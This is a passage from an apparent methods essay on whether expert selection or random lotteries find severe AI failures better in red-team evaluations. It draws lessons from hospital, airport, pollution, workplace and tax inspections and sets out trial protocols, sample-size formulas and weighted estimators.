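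That threefold figure is the most favourable result for expert choice in Gujarat, but it comes from a simulation and depends on the model. The 2014 working paper used a different model and measure, the cost an inspection imposes on a plant through penalties and required equipment. The average inspection imposed about $2,650 in the group left to the officers' discretion, roughly twice the $1,340 in the group with added random inspections. Both comparisons favour the officers' choices, although the second group's average also includes inspections the officers chose.

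Part of the officers' advantage came from how the board used inspection findings. The board imposed its harshest penalties mainly on plants that exceeded the legal limit at least fivefold, so finding a moderate polluter usually led to little more than a warning. The additional inspections increased the share of pollution readings within the limit from 61% to about 65% but did not clearly reduce average pollution. Random inspections might have achieved more under a different penalty policy.

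The officers outperformed the simulated lottery, but Duflo and colleagues judged the officers' information on plant pollution to be poor and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Outperforming a lottery is a low standard for a regulator that could also improve the data it uses to make its choices.

### Using a lottery to improve targeting

Inspectors can use a lottery to improve their selection rule as well as test it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates and assigned some of its inspections among them at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measured the effect of these inspections by comparing the workplaces selected by the lottery with others that had been eligible. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next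 five years, a reduction of 9%.

This estimate was possible because a lottery decided which eligible workplaces were inspected. If OSHA had picked the most worrying ones, injuries there might have stayed high even if the inspections helped, and a simple comparison would have made the inspections look useless.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to find which kinds of workplace had benefited most, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by concentrating on them. A simpler rule, which sent inspectors to the workplaces with the most expected injuries, would have done nearly as well.

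The two rules can select different workplaces because a workplace can have many injuries that an inspector can't prevent. Similarly, an AI model can have many failures that its developer already knows about and is repairing. An evaluator who wants to reduce harm should therefore consider what a test will change as well as how likely it is to find a failure. This distinction made little difference for OSHA, but an AI evaluator can't assume the same.

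The study's twofold improvement is an estimate of what new targeting rules would have achieved if OSHA had used them. It applies only to workplaces that OSHA had already selected for their high injury rates, so the gain from targeting among all workplaces could be larger or smaller. The study is evidence that an algorithm can use records to predict where inspections will help, but it doesn't show that inspectors can make those predictions by judgement. Tax authorities similarly use random audits to learn which returns deserve attention.

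### What carries over to AI models

| | What the selectors knew | Most serious outcome counted | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sites | Central data on each site, plus staff concerns | Threats to patients' rights or safety, or to important data | Similar sites with low trigger scores, visited at about the same time | 1.1 times as many visits found a Major or Critical problem; 1.9 times as many found a Critical one |
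| Airport passengers | Usually less than 30 seconds of observation | Arrests, forged documents and illegal items | A lottery, with different timing and unequal routes to arrest | 4 to 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger |
| Polluting plants | Earlier inspections, complaints and licence records | Pollution above ten times the limit | Similar plants with random inspections added | Few extra extreme polluters from random inspections; three times the abatement from officers' choices in a simulation |
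| Workplaces | Injury records | Serious injuries | Eligible workplaces in the same lottery | Up to twice as many injuries prevented in a simulation |

The officers with the least information had the highest reported ratios, but this doesn't mean that information is unimportant. High-risk passengers were rare, which made a large ratio possible, and the airport study had the poorest matching of the four. TEMPER had much better matching, but its main outcome was so common that no method could have done much better than its controls.

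Common outcomes make comparison difficult in AI red-teaming, as they did in TEMPER. Every model failed in the 2025 red-teaming competition, for example. A stricter definition of failure leaves more room for a difference but fewer cases to compare. With 42 pairs, TEMPER could not establish whether a near doubling of Critical findings was real.

The airport study's unequal thresholds also have a close parallel in AI testing. Suppose an evaluator gave both expert and random picks a "deep dive" like OpenAI's, but only when early automated results were worrying. The experts would tend to pick models close to the warning level, so more of their picks would get the deeper test. Some of the extra failures found in the experts' picks would then come from deeper testing instead of better selection. A fair comparison would give the deep dive either to every model or to none of them.

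Of the four results, Gujarat's is the best evidence that experienced officials can find extreme cases, but their advantage came from dealing with the same plants for years. AI experts have a similar advantage with products that have been in use long enough to have records of incidents and repairs. They have less information about a newly released model, although results from the developer's earlier models may help. The Gujarat result therefore supports expert choice more strongly among established deployments than among new models.

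Records are useful only if selectors know which parts matter. TEMPER's teams had plenty of data, yet some of their standard triggers predicted nothing. The red-teaming competitions suggest that AI developers who choose models by capability could also be relying on the wrong information.

The benefits estimated for pollution and workplace safety do not carry over so easily, because they depend on what happened after an inspection. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, whereas an outside AI evaluator may only be able to report a flaw and hope that the developer repairs it. A threefold increase in abatement therefore does not imply a threefold increase in failures found. Picking the right model may also matter much more than picking the right plant, because many AI products share the same few models.

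These inspection records don't show whether experts can pick out extremely severe cases, which is their biggest gap. TEMPER's monitors found nothing that endangered a whole trial, SPOT's study did not measure terrorism, and OSHA's figures count injuries without comparing the harm from the worst accidents with the harm from the rest. Even in Gujarat, inspectors found only 22 plants above ten times the limit in the first year, across both groups. The gap matters for AI because, if harm has a tail index near 1.1, most of it could come from failures hundreds of times worse than a typical one.

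## How to compare expert and random picks fairly

Neither the hospital study nor the airport study was a fully fair comparison. TEMPER's monitors knew which kind of visit they were making, and the airport study's two groups of passengers went through different checks. An experiment on AI systems could avoid both problems.

Suppose the organisers have a pool of 2,000 deployments and want to know whether a panel of experts finds severe failures more often than random selection does. They select 400 deployments by each method and test each deployment for eight hours. The same design would work for whole models or prompts, with longer or shorter tests.

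### The protocol

1. List every deployment in the pool and record which version of each was available on a fixed date.
2. Write down what counts as a severe failure, how many attempts testers get, and how to interpret each possible result.
3. Have the experts rank all 2,000 deployments before anyone tests them, and leave the ranking with an outsider. The top 400 are the experts' picks.
4. Draw 400 deployments by lottery from the whole pool, including those near the top of the ranking.
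5. Merge the two lists, shuffle them, and assign the deployments to testers at random.
6. Give every deployment the same hours, access and tools, without telling the testers which method picked it.
7. Have graders score the findings, also without knowing which method picked the deployment.
8. Open the ranking and compare the groups.

Having experts rank the whole pool takes longer than having them name 400 picks, but it shows how low they ranked any failing deployments that only random selection found. At 15 minutes per deployment, ranking takes 500 hours, or 1.25 hours per pick. Adding that to 8 hours of testing per pick gives 9.25 hours, so the experts need a lift of more than 9.25/8, or about 1.16, to find more failures than random selection would in the same total hours.

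On average, 80 deployments will be on both lists. Testers should test each of these once, and the organisers should count the result in both groups. Leaving them out of the random group would make the experts look better than they are. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 deployments have a severe failure that the test would reveal, and the experts' 400 picks include 24 of them. The experts' rate is 6%, a random draw averages 2%, and the lift is 3. But only 16 of the 1,600 deployments that the experts didn't pick have such a failure. Without the shared picks, the random group's average rate would fall to 1% and the lift would seem to be 6, although even a perfect ranking can't have a lift above 5 when it picks a fifth of the pool.

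The organisers also shouldn't choose the random picks to resemble the experts' picks. If popular products fail more often and the experts noticed this, matching the groups on popularity would hide part of the experts' advantage.

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of hours. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack got 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single try. They also sent 160 requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The protocol therefore has to limit how often testers can run each scenario. It should also tell testers who find a severe failure to keep going until their eight hours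 are up, in case there is a worse one.

### Grading without favouritism

Graders' mistakes can hide a real difference between the groups or create a false one. If a grader recognises a share t of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless results, the measured failure rate is

t × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. A grader judges 80% of each system's results correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

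False alarms distort the comparison more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches every true failure but also flags 3% of harmless deployments. True failure rates of 6% for expert picks and 2% for random picks would then be measured as 8.8% and 4.9%, and the lift would shrink from 3 to 1.8. False alarms can also be more common for some developers' models than for others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. If the experts had favoured Claude models, this mistake would have made the experts seem better at finding failures. At least two people should therefore reproduce each severe finding before it counts, and graders should recheck a sample of the results marked harmless.

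A severity scale needs examples as well as definitions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one category of a published set of "harmful" prompts and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt in ten. TEMPER's organisers wrote detailed guidance on grades and added new kinds of problem as they arose. Their review committee compared similar findings from different visits to keep the grades consistent, and the final grades took account of each hospital's reply. An AI trial could copy all of this, but it should not copy TEMPER's rule that several lesser problems can add up to a Critical one, because the question here is about single failures that do great harm.

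The people who rank the deployments can't also test them. Even outside testers may suspect that an obscure spreadsheet plug-in was picked at random, so the organisers should ask them to guess how each deployment was chosen. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. Developers shouldn't see the ranking either, since they could fix the most suspect products first. TEMPER handled this by not telling hospital staff about the study or the reason for a visit.

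Stenning and colleagues aimed to make both visits in a pair within 28 days, but five control visits came later, one of them by four months. AI products can change much faster than that. Testing stored copies would solve the problem, but outside evaluators often can't get them. Shuffling the test order at least spreads the updates evenly over both groups. Shuffling also helps when testers must report a dangerous flaw to the developer at once, because the repair may remove it from deployments not yet tested.

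### How many tests it takes

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of tests needed in each group to tell a failure rate p from a rate q. With m as the average of the two rates, it is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)².

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of wrongly finding a difference when the two rates are equal. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference when the rates are p and q.

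| Experts' failure rate | Random failure rate | Lift | Tests per group (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 75 |
| 6% | 2% | 3 | 375 |
| 6% | 3% | 2 | 750 |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 2,300 |
| 0.6% | 0.2% | 3 | 3,900 |

When failures are ten times rarer, detecting a lift of 3 takes about ten times as many tests. The pool must also contain at least 1,125 deployments for experts who pick 375 to achieve that lift. The formula is approximate. An exact statistical test is safer when failures are few, but it would need about 50 more tests per group in the second row.

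A trial may need even more tests when several products are built on the same model, because they can share its flaws and the formula assumes independent results. If each model underlies 20 picks, and results from the same model have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs nearly three times as many tests to show how the experts would do on future pools. Some trials compare paired results, such as two models' answers to the same question. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a common way of adapting standard calculators to such pairs gives only half the required sample size.

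These sample sizes are realistic for prompts, difficult for deployments and impractical for full red-teaming campaigns. At Microsoft's former pace of two operations a month, 750 would take about 31 years. Hickey and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't reach the required size should calculate what a smaller study could detect, choose a broader outcome that occurs more often, or join with other centres. With 100 tests per group, a trial has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 2%, but several institutes could run trials of that size under one protocol and combine the results. A broader outcome would be less useful here because it would include milder failures that may follow a different pattern.

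One or both groups may also show no severe failures. If both are clean, the lift can't be estimated, but the random picks still give a likely upper limit on the pool's severe failure rate. The chance of n clean results, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the true rate p is about 3/n, so after n clean random picks, the true rate is probably below 3/n (the rule of three). If all 400 random picks are clean, the pool's rate is probably below 0.75%, so up to about 15 of the 2,000 deployments could still have a severe failure that the test would reveal. Four hundred clean expert picks don't give this limit because they aren't a random sample of the pool.

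### Why average harm is a poor outcome

Severity-weighted lift compares the average harm per pick, which is unstable when harm is heavy-tailed. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) describes how the error shrinks as a sample grows. When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the typical error in the sum of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α), so the error in the average shrinks roughly as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5 this rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a thin tail.

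Taleb's figures for samples of up to 100 imply that halving the error takes more data than the formula suggests, about 13 times as much at α = 1.5. Even at α = 3, where the variance is finite, an average of 543 losses is only about as stable as an average of 30 values from a bell curve. In the example, the random group would contain about eight severe failures. If one of them did 100 units of harm, it would do more harm than 24 average failures in the experts' group, which would total about 72 units.

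*Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) describes a similar problem in online experiments, where a few customers' spending strongly affects the average. Larger samples would help, but they are often impractical for companies.

Better ways of averaging don't solve the problem. The median of means, for example, splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the middle result, which makes a wildly wrong estimate less likely. But *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) presents a proof that no method can beat the slow rate for every heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose two pools of 2,000 deployments are identical except that one contains a single catastrophic failure. A lottery that picks 400 deployments will miss that failure 80% of the time, and then no calculation can tell the pools apart because their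 data will look the same.

The share of picks with a severe failure is a better main outcome because the sample sizes above apply to it and one extreme case can't change it much. However, it doesn't show how bad each failure is. The organisers can partly correct this by setting a second, higher threshold, though few failures will reach it.

Another option is to cap the harm from each failure at a ceiling, such as 100 units. A failure of 50 units still counts for more than one of 5, but a failure of 10,000 counts the same as one of 100. How much harm the cap leaves out depends on how heavy the tail is, which is unknown. If α is 1.5, the capped average is 93% of the true average, but if α is 1.1, it is only 43%. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) notes that a related method, which cuts off large values, works well even with infinite variance but requires facts about the distribution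 that can't be learned from the data alone. As with the severity threshold, the organisers have to choose the ceiling before testing.

The severity of the worst failure found is close to what many evaluators care about most, but it depends heavily on luck. Suppose red-teaming finds 24 failures in the experts' picks and a different 8 in the random picks, and severity is unrelated to how the models were picked. The worst of the 32 failures will come from the random picks a quarter of the time. Evaluators should describe the worst failures individually but not use them to decide which method is better.

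### One sample that can score many rankings

A trial with one panel mostly shows how good that panel is. Testing four panels the same way would take up to 400 more tests for each panel after the first. Fewer tests are needed if all the panels are scored using results from a single sample in which every deployment had a known chance of selection.

The method relies on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since 1952. It divides each result by the item's inclusion probability. A failing deployment with a one-in-ten chance of selection will be missing from nine samples in ten, so when it does appear it counts as ten failures. Over many samples, its average contribution is 1/10 × 10 = 1, which is correct. For any list of picks, the estimated number of failures is

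sum of y/π over the tested items on the list,

where y is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the inclusion probability. Dividing by the length of the list gives its failure rate. The estimated lift is that rate divided by the estimated rate for the whole pool.

For example, suppose a pool of 1,000 deployments includes 200 agents that can move money or change files. The organisers test 100 of these agents (π = 1/2) and 80 of the other 800 deployments (π = 1/10). They find 10 severe failures among the tested agents and 2 among the other tested deployments. Two panels had ranked the pool beforehand.

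| | Failures found at π = 1/2 | Failures found at π = 1/10 | Estimated failures | Estimated rate | Estimated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool of 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 4% | 1 |
| Panel A's top 100 | 5 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Panel B's top 100 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 14% | 3.5 |

Without the weights, the pool's failure rate would seem to be 6.7% (12 of 180), because the organisers tested so many of the riskier agents. Panel A would also seem better than panel B, with five failures to three. The organisers don't need a separate random group, because they can use the whole sample to estimate what a lottery would find.

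The method's main weakness is that one heavily weighted failure can dominate the estimate. In the example, panel B's score depends mostly on one failure with a weight of 10. If the sample had missed that deployment, panel B's estimated lift would have been about 1.3. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that weighted estimates for language models were sometimes far too high because a single rare failure accounted for most of the total. Weighting harm this way would make the problem worse, since a large weight could multiply an extreme loss.

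Researchers already use this approach to compare search engines, because nobody can read every document a search might return. Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, had people judge a weighted sample of documents and used the judgements to score many systems. The same judgements can be used to score a new system that wasn't used to choose the sample. Li and Kanoulas note that a ratio of two estimates, such as lift, can be slightly biased, but the bias tends to shrink as the sample grows. The rule being scored doesn't need to be random, as *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) points out, so the approach can also score a fixed expert ranking.

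Organisers should set higher inclusion probabilities for deployments near the top of any panel's list. A plain lottery of 400 from the pool of 2,000 would include only about 80 of a panel's 400 picks, and about 5 of the 24 failures among them. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case in which uniform sampling often gave extremely high or low estimates for a rule that chose the ten best options. Weighting the lottery this way saves the most tests when the panels' lists overlap, because one test can then help to score several panels.

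Every deployment should have some chance of being selected. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used data from randomly assigned reviewers to evaluate other ways of assigning them, but many of the alternatives included reviewer-paper pairings that the original lottery could never have produced. The data contain no results for those pairings, and weighting the other results can't supply them.

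The simplest way to give each deployment its own probability is to flip a separate biased coin for each one, but the total number of tests then varies. With the example's probabilities, the total would differ from the planned 180 by more than 11 about a third of the time. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, recommend adjusting the coins, then repeating the whole draw until it gives exactly the planned number. The adjustment ensures that each item keeps its intended probability. They proved that in large samples this method is at least as precise as ordinary coin flips. They also found that a plain lottery can be more precise than either method if the probabilities come from very bad predictions.

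Predictions can also help after the sample is drawn. An automated screen might estimate every deployment's chance of failing. The organisers add up these estimates for a panel's whole list, then correct the sum by adding (result − prediction)/π for each deployment on the list that was fully tested. Skalnes and Oberst describe this as the generalised difference estimator. Good predictions keep the corrections small and make the total less variable, while bad ones add noise.

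The same sample can show whether the panel does better than simple rules, such as picking the newest deployments or those with the most users. All the rankings have to be finished before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the panel could put the known failures at the top.

### Which results would favour each method

If the trial with 400 picks per group produced 24 severe failures in the experts' group and 8 in the random group, the estimated lift would be 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 6.6. That would favour the experts, because even the low end is above the 1.16 needed to justify the ranking. The case for the experts would be stronger if they also did better at the higher severity threshold and beat the simple rules.

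Four failures for the experts and 12 for the lottery would favour random choice. The interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.03, so the experts' choices would not justify the extra hours. This could happen if the experts had a large blind spot.

Twelve failures in each group would favour neither method, but the lift could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 2.2, so the experts might be half as good as the lottery or twice as good. Showing that two methods are nearly equal takes far more data than showing that one is three times as good. If the true failure rate is 2% in both groups, a trial would need about 4,700 tests per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a lift of 1.5.

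A trial would also be inconclusive if almost every pick failed, as in the 2025 red-teaming competition, or if almost none did. If testers could usually guess which method had picked a deployment, a lift from expert selection should count only if graders who did not know the method could reproduce the failures and the records showed equal effort on both groups.

The number of severe failures and the total harm might also favor different methods. Suppose the experts found 24 severe failures and the lottery found 8, but one of the lottery's did more harm than all the other failures combined. The trial would show that the experts find severe failures more often, but not which method finds more harm. Only further trials or a much larger pool could settle that.

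## How to divide an evaluation budget

An evaluator who wants to find as many severe failures as possible should test wherever they are most likely. An evaluator who wants to estimate how many there are in the whole pool also has to test deployments that seem safe, because a low failure rate in a large group can add up to many failures.

### Finding failures and estimating the total

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 deployments and can test 100 of them. Experts consider 100 of the 1,000 risky. A standard test has a 2.5% chance of exposing a severe failure in each risky deployment and a 0.1% chance in each of the other 900. Testing all 1,000 would expose 3.4 severe failures on average, 2.5 in the risky group and 0.9 in the rest.

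| Tests of risky deployments | Tests of the others | Average failures found | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | no unbiased estimate |
| 80 | 20 | 2.02 | 6.3 |
| 35 | 65 | 0.94 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.34 | 5.5 |

Testing only the risky group finds the most failures, about seven times as many as the uniform choice in the last row. The third row gives the most precise unbiased estimate of the total, meaning an estimate that is right on average over many samples. It follows a formula named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If group h has N_h members whose results have standard deviation σ_h, its share of n tests is

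n_h = n × N_h σ_h ÷ (sum of N_j σ_j over all groups).

When each test either finds a severe failure or doesn't, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. That gives 0.156 for the risky group and 0.032 for the others. Multiplying each by its group's size gives 15.6 and 28.4, so the risky group gets about 35% of the tests.

The formula works because each group adds roughly N_h²σ_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimated total, and one more test in the group reduces this by about N_h²σ_h²/n_h². If the reduction were larger in one group than in another, the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving a test to the group with the larger reduction. At the optimum the reductions are therefore equal, which makes n_h proportional to N_hσ_h. For rare failures σ is close to √p, where p is the probability of failure, so a deployment that is 25 times as likely to fail gets about five times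 as many tests. The square-root rule for searching without a memory gives the same ratio.

With so few tests, even the best unbiased estimate of the total number of failures has a typical error of 4.0, which is larger than the total of 3.4. Reducing the error to half the total would take about 315 tests, including tests of all 100 risky deployments.

An evaluator who tested only the risky group and assumed the rest had no failures would usually come closer to the true total here, missing 0.9 failures on average. This works only because the other 900 are that safe. If 2% of them failed, the evaluator would miss 18 failures and have no evidence of the mistake. Randomly testing 20 of the 900 would give a 33% chance of finding at least one of those failures, and testing 65 would give a 73% chance. When failures are this rare, random tests are more useful for catching a large error in the experts'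 assumptions than for estimating the total precisely.

Neyman's formula also requires σ for each group, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated it with a smaller model. They had the smaller model answer each benchmark question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers disagreed. They then tested the larger model more heavily on the groups with more disagreement. With 70 questions, the squared error of the estimated score was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. On average, the method needed about 23% fewer graded answers for the same precision.

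The researchers kept their allocation fairly even by adding 0.75 to each group's estimated σ. Because σ can't exceed 0.5, no group's weight per question was more than about 1.7 times another's. In the example with 1,000 deployments, adding 0.75 would give the risky group 11 tests instead of 35, so an evaluator looking for rare failures would need to add a much smaller number.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own selection probability, but this did worse than uniform sampling. When the small model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger one, that question was unlikely to be selected but had a very large weight when it was. An expert who is confidently wrong about a deployment would cause the same problem. Sorting deployments into a few broad groups limits the effect of such errors.

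The formula works for failure counts, and also for harm if harm has a finite variance. With a tail index of 2 or less, σ is infinite, so the evaluator has to use failure counts or capped harm instead. If the cost per test differs between groups, the standard correction is to divide each group's N_hσ_h by the square root of its cost per test.

### Reasons for a random share

An evaluator who only wants to find failures and trusts the experts completely should let them assign the whole budget. In the example, each test moved from the risky group to the others reduces the number of failures found by 0.024 on average. The random share, which is the part of the budget assigned by lottery, therefore needs another justification.

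One reason to split the budget is that experts' first picks are usually better than their fiftieth. Suppose a random pick has a 2% chance of failing, while the experts' first 20 picks each have a 10% chance, the next 20 have 5% and the next 20 have 2.5%. If experts take two hours to choose a deployment and testing it takes eight, their pick is worth the extra time only if it is more than 1.25 times as likely to fail as a random one. The third set is exactly 1.25 times as likely, so if later picks are no better, the evaluator could choose the last 40 of 100 tests at random and lose nothing. The first 60 picks are on average 2.9 times as likely to fail as random ones, and an evaluator who relied on that average would wrongly follow the experts all the way down the list. If the experts have already ranked the whole pool, their picks take no extra time, so the evaluator should switch to random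 picks only when the experts' next pick is no better than a random one.

Possible blind spots are a stronger reason to include some random tests, especially for an evaluator who will test again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 900 supposedly safe deployments fail at 5%, twice the rate of the risky group. Moving 20 of the 100 tests to them lowers the expected number of failures found in the first round by about 0.38, so it would not be worthwhile in a one-off evaluation. But if the 900 are that dangerous, the 20 tests have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. The evaluator could then find 5 failures per round instead of 2.5 in later rounds on similar pools. Given the 10% and 64% probabilities, the expected gain is 0.16 failures per later round, which makes up for the initial loss by the third later round.

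The lottery also provides a check on the ranking, since evaluators need a random sample to measure the lift from experts' picks. European farm-payment rules require this kind of check. Officials inspect some of the farmers who claim payments. Two of the four versions of *Selection of the control sample* retained in UK law tell them to choose 20% to 25% of the required minimum at random for certain payments and the rest by risk. Each year they compare the errors found in the two samples, such as differences between declared and actual land area, and use the results to update the risk analysis. A related rule, *Selection of aid applicants to be subjected to on-the-spot checks*, sets the same range "to provide the element of representativeness".

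The farm rule includes no calculation to justify its range, and one version lets officials use either method without a fixed share. It also requires officials to tell each inspector why they selected a farmer, so the comparison isn't blind. An AI evaluator could adopt the annual comparison but should not tell testers why it selected each model.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors in the US, also combines the two methods. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors generally use both risk-based and random selection to choose which audits to review, and the audit firm can't limit or influence the choice. Within each selected audit, inspectors focus on areas that are complex or more likely to contain errors. The randomly selected audits therefore show what a targeted review finds in an ordinary audit, but they don't measure how many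 errors the whole audit contains.

### Deterrence

A developer that knows evaluators will never test its product has nothing to fear from them. A lottery changes this if it covers the whole pool and the developer can't predict the draw. Suppose a developer would save an amount g by skipping a safety measure. Let π be the chance that evaluators select the product, d the chance that their test exposes the omission, and F the cost to the developer if it does, including penalties, repairs and lost sales. For a developer that considers only expected costs, the threat is strong enough if

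π × d × F > g.

Suppose skipping the measure saves the developer $100,000, a test exposes the omission half the time, and exposure costs the developer $4 million. The developer has a financial reason to keep the measure if π, the chance that a deployment is tested, is above 5%. If evaluators test only the risky group, π is zero for the other 900 deployments, and no penalty is large enough to deter skipping the measure. With 20 random tests among the 900, π is 2.2%, which is enough to deter the omission if it saves up to about $44,000. To deter it when it saves $100,000, either the evaluators would need to run 45 random tests or exposure would need to cost the developer about $9 million.

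Targeting also deters developers, but partly from looking risky. If evaluators always test deployments that can move money, a developer might describe one in a way that avoids the category. A lottery makes this less worthwhile. Neither method can deter a failure that the developer doesn't know about, though the prospect of a test may persuade the developer to look for one.

The experiments on workplaces and factories provide some evidence from random inspections, but they don't isolate the effect of the threat of inspection. The 9% fall in serious injuries at US workplaces measures the effect of being inspected, because the comparison workplaces were in the same lottery and so faced the same threat.

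In Gujarat, the added random inspections did not clearly reduce average pollution. This fits the deterrence condition, because the harshest penalties fell mainly on extreme polluters. Most other polluters faced a small penalty F, and raising π does little when F is close to zero. An outside AI evaluator has the same weakness if it can only send the developer a private report.

### Targeted and random tax audits

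Tax authorities have to find unpaid tax and estimate how much they are missing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) traditionally did this with two separate sets of audits, one targeted at suspicious returns and one random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single set of audits could do both.

The researchers simulated audit selection using the detailed results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the real auditors' findings on those returns a year late, as the IRS often does, so its choices in the first two years were random. They repeated the simulation with 20 different subsets of the data.

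Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, chooses each year's audits in six steps:

1. Use earlier audits to predict how much extra tax each return would yield.
2. Select a set number of returns with the highest predictions. This number can be zero.
3. Turn the other predictions into weights. An adjustable setting makes the weights nearly equal or concentrates them on the highest predictions.
4. Put returns with similar weights into the same group.
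5. For each remaining audit, draw a group with probability proportional to its average weight, then draw a return at random from that group.
6. Estimate the total by dividing each result by that return's inclusion probability (Horvitz–Thompson weighting).

The table compares this method with simpler ones. "Bias" is the average error over the repeated simulations, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the error.

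| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random; estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits; estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
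| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the methods that used predictions found more than three times as much tax as random selection. The differences between these methods were small enough to be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues conclude that even a 10% random share can reduce the bias of pure targeting by a factor of more than 2.5, and the loss of revenue was at most modest.

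But an unbiased method can still give a poor estimate in any one year. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 19% for pure targeting, 31% for the version of Adaptive Bin Sampling that found the most tax, and only about 10% for the mixture of targeted and random audits with a model-based estimate. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method because US rules have called for statistically valid estimates, which a biased model can't guarantee. An AI evaluator without such a rule might reasonably accept a small bias in return for a much steadier estimate, as long as it keeps checking the model with random tests.

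Pure targeting did so well partly because its predictions were rough and the pool changed every year, so it also picked many ordinary returns and kept learning about them. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough with a larger pool and budget. They also tested a bonus for returns whose yield was hard to predict. It led to more audits of people with high incomes, whose results varied most, but didn't find more tax. A red team that favours whatever its experts are least sure about could similarly spend its budget on noisy cases that teach it little.

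These gains may be smaller for severe AI failures, which are much rarer. Nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200, so the program had many examples to learn from. Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make a taxpayer less compliant. A developer that passes a random test might likewise become less careful, which would offset some of the deterrence.

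The IRS has since adopted a similar mixture. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS research sample for tax year 2021 contained 4,000 returns. The IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of underpayment, then drew 1,500 of the sample (37.5%) at random from within those groups, so every return had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because a model predicted a large change in tax.

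GAO criticised the IRS for making this change before evaluating the new sampling method against the traditional one, and for setting no performance targets to judge whether the new method worked. The smaller sample also made some estimates less certain. For example, the number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. An evaluator who cuts the random share should first work out which groups will have too few tests left.

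### A proposal for auditing AI research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes choosing which work to check inside AI companies partly by discretion and partly at random. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. The audits would test people instead of models, by asking the staff responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could.

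Auditors would have a fixed budget and could choose work that is important, new, or apparently short of human review. But Bodkin and colleagues want a portion of the audits to come from a random draw or from sampling across the company's departments, so that trends over time are meaningful. They don't say how large that portion should be, but they calculate how many random audits it takes to see at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

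| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

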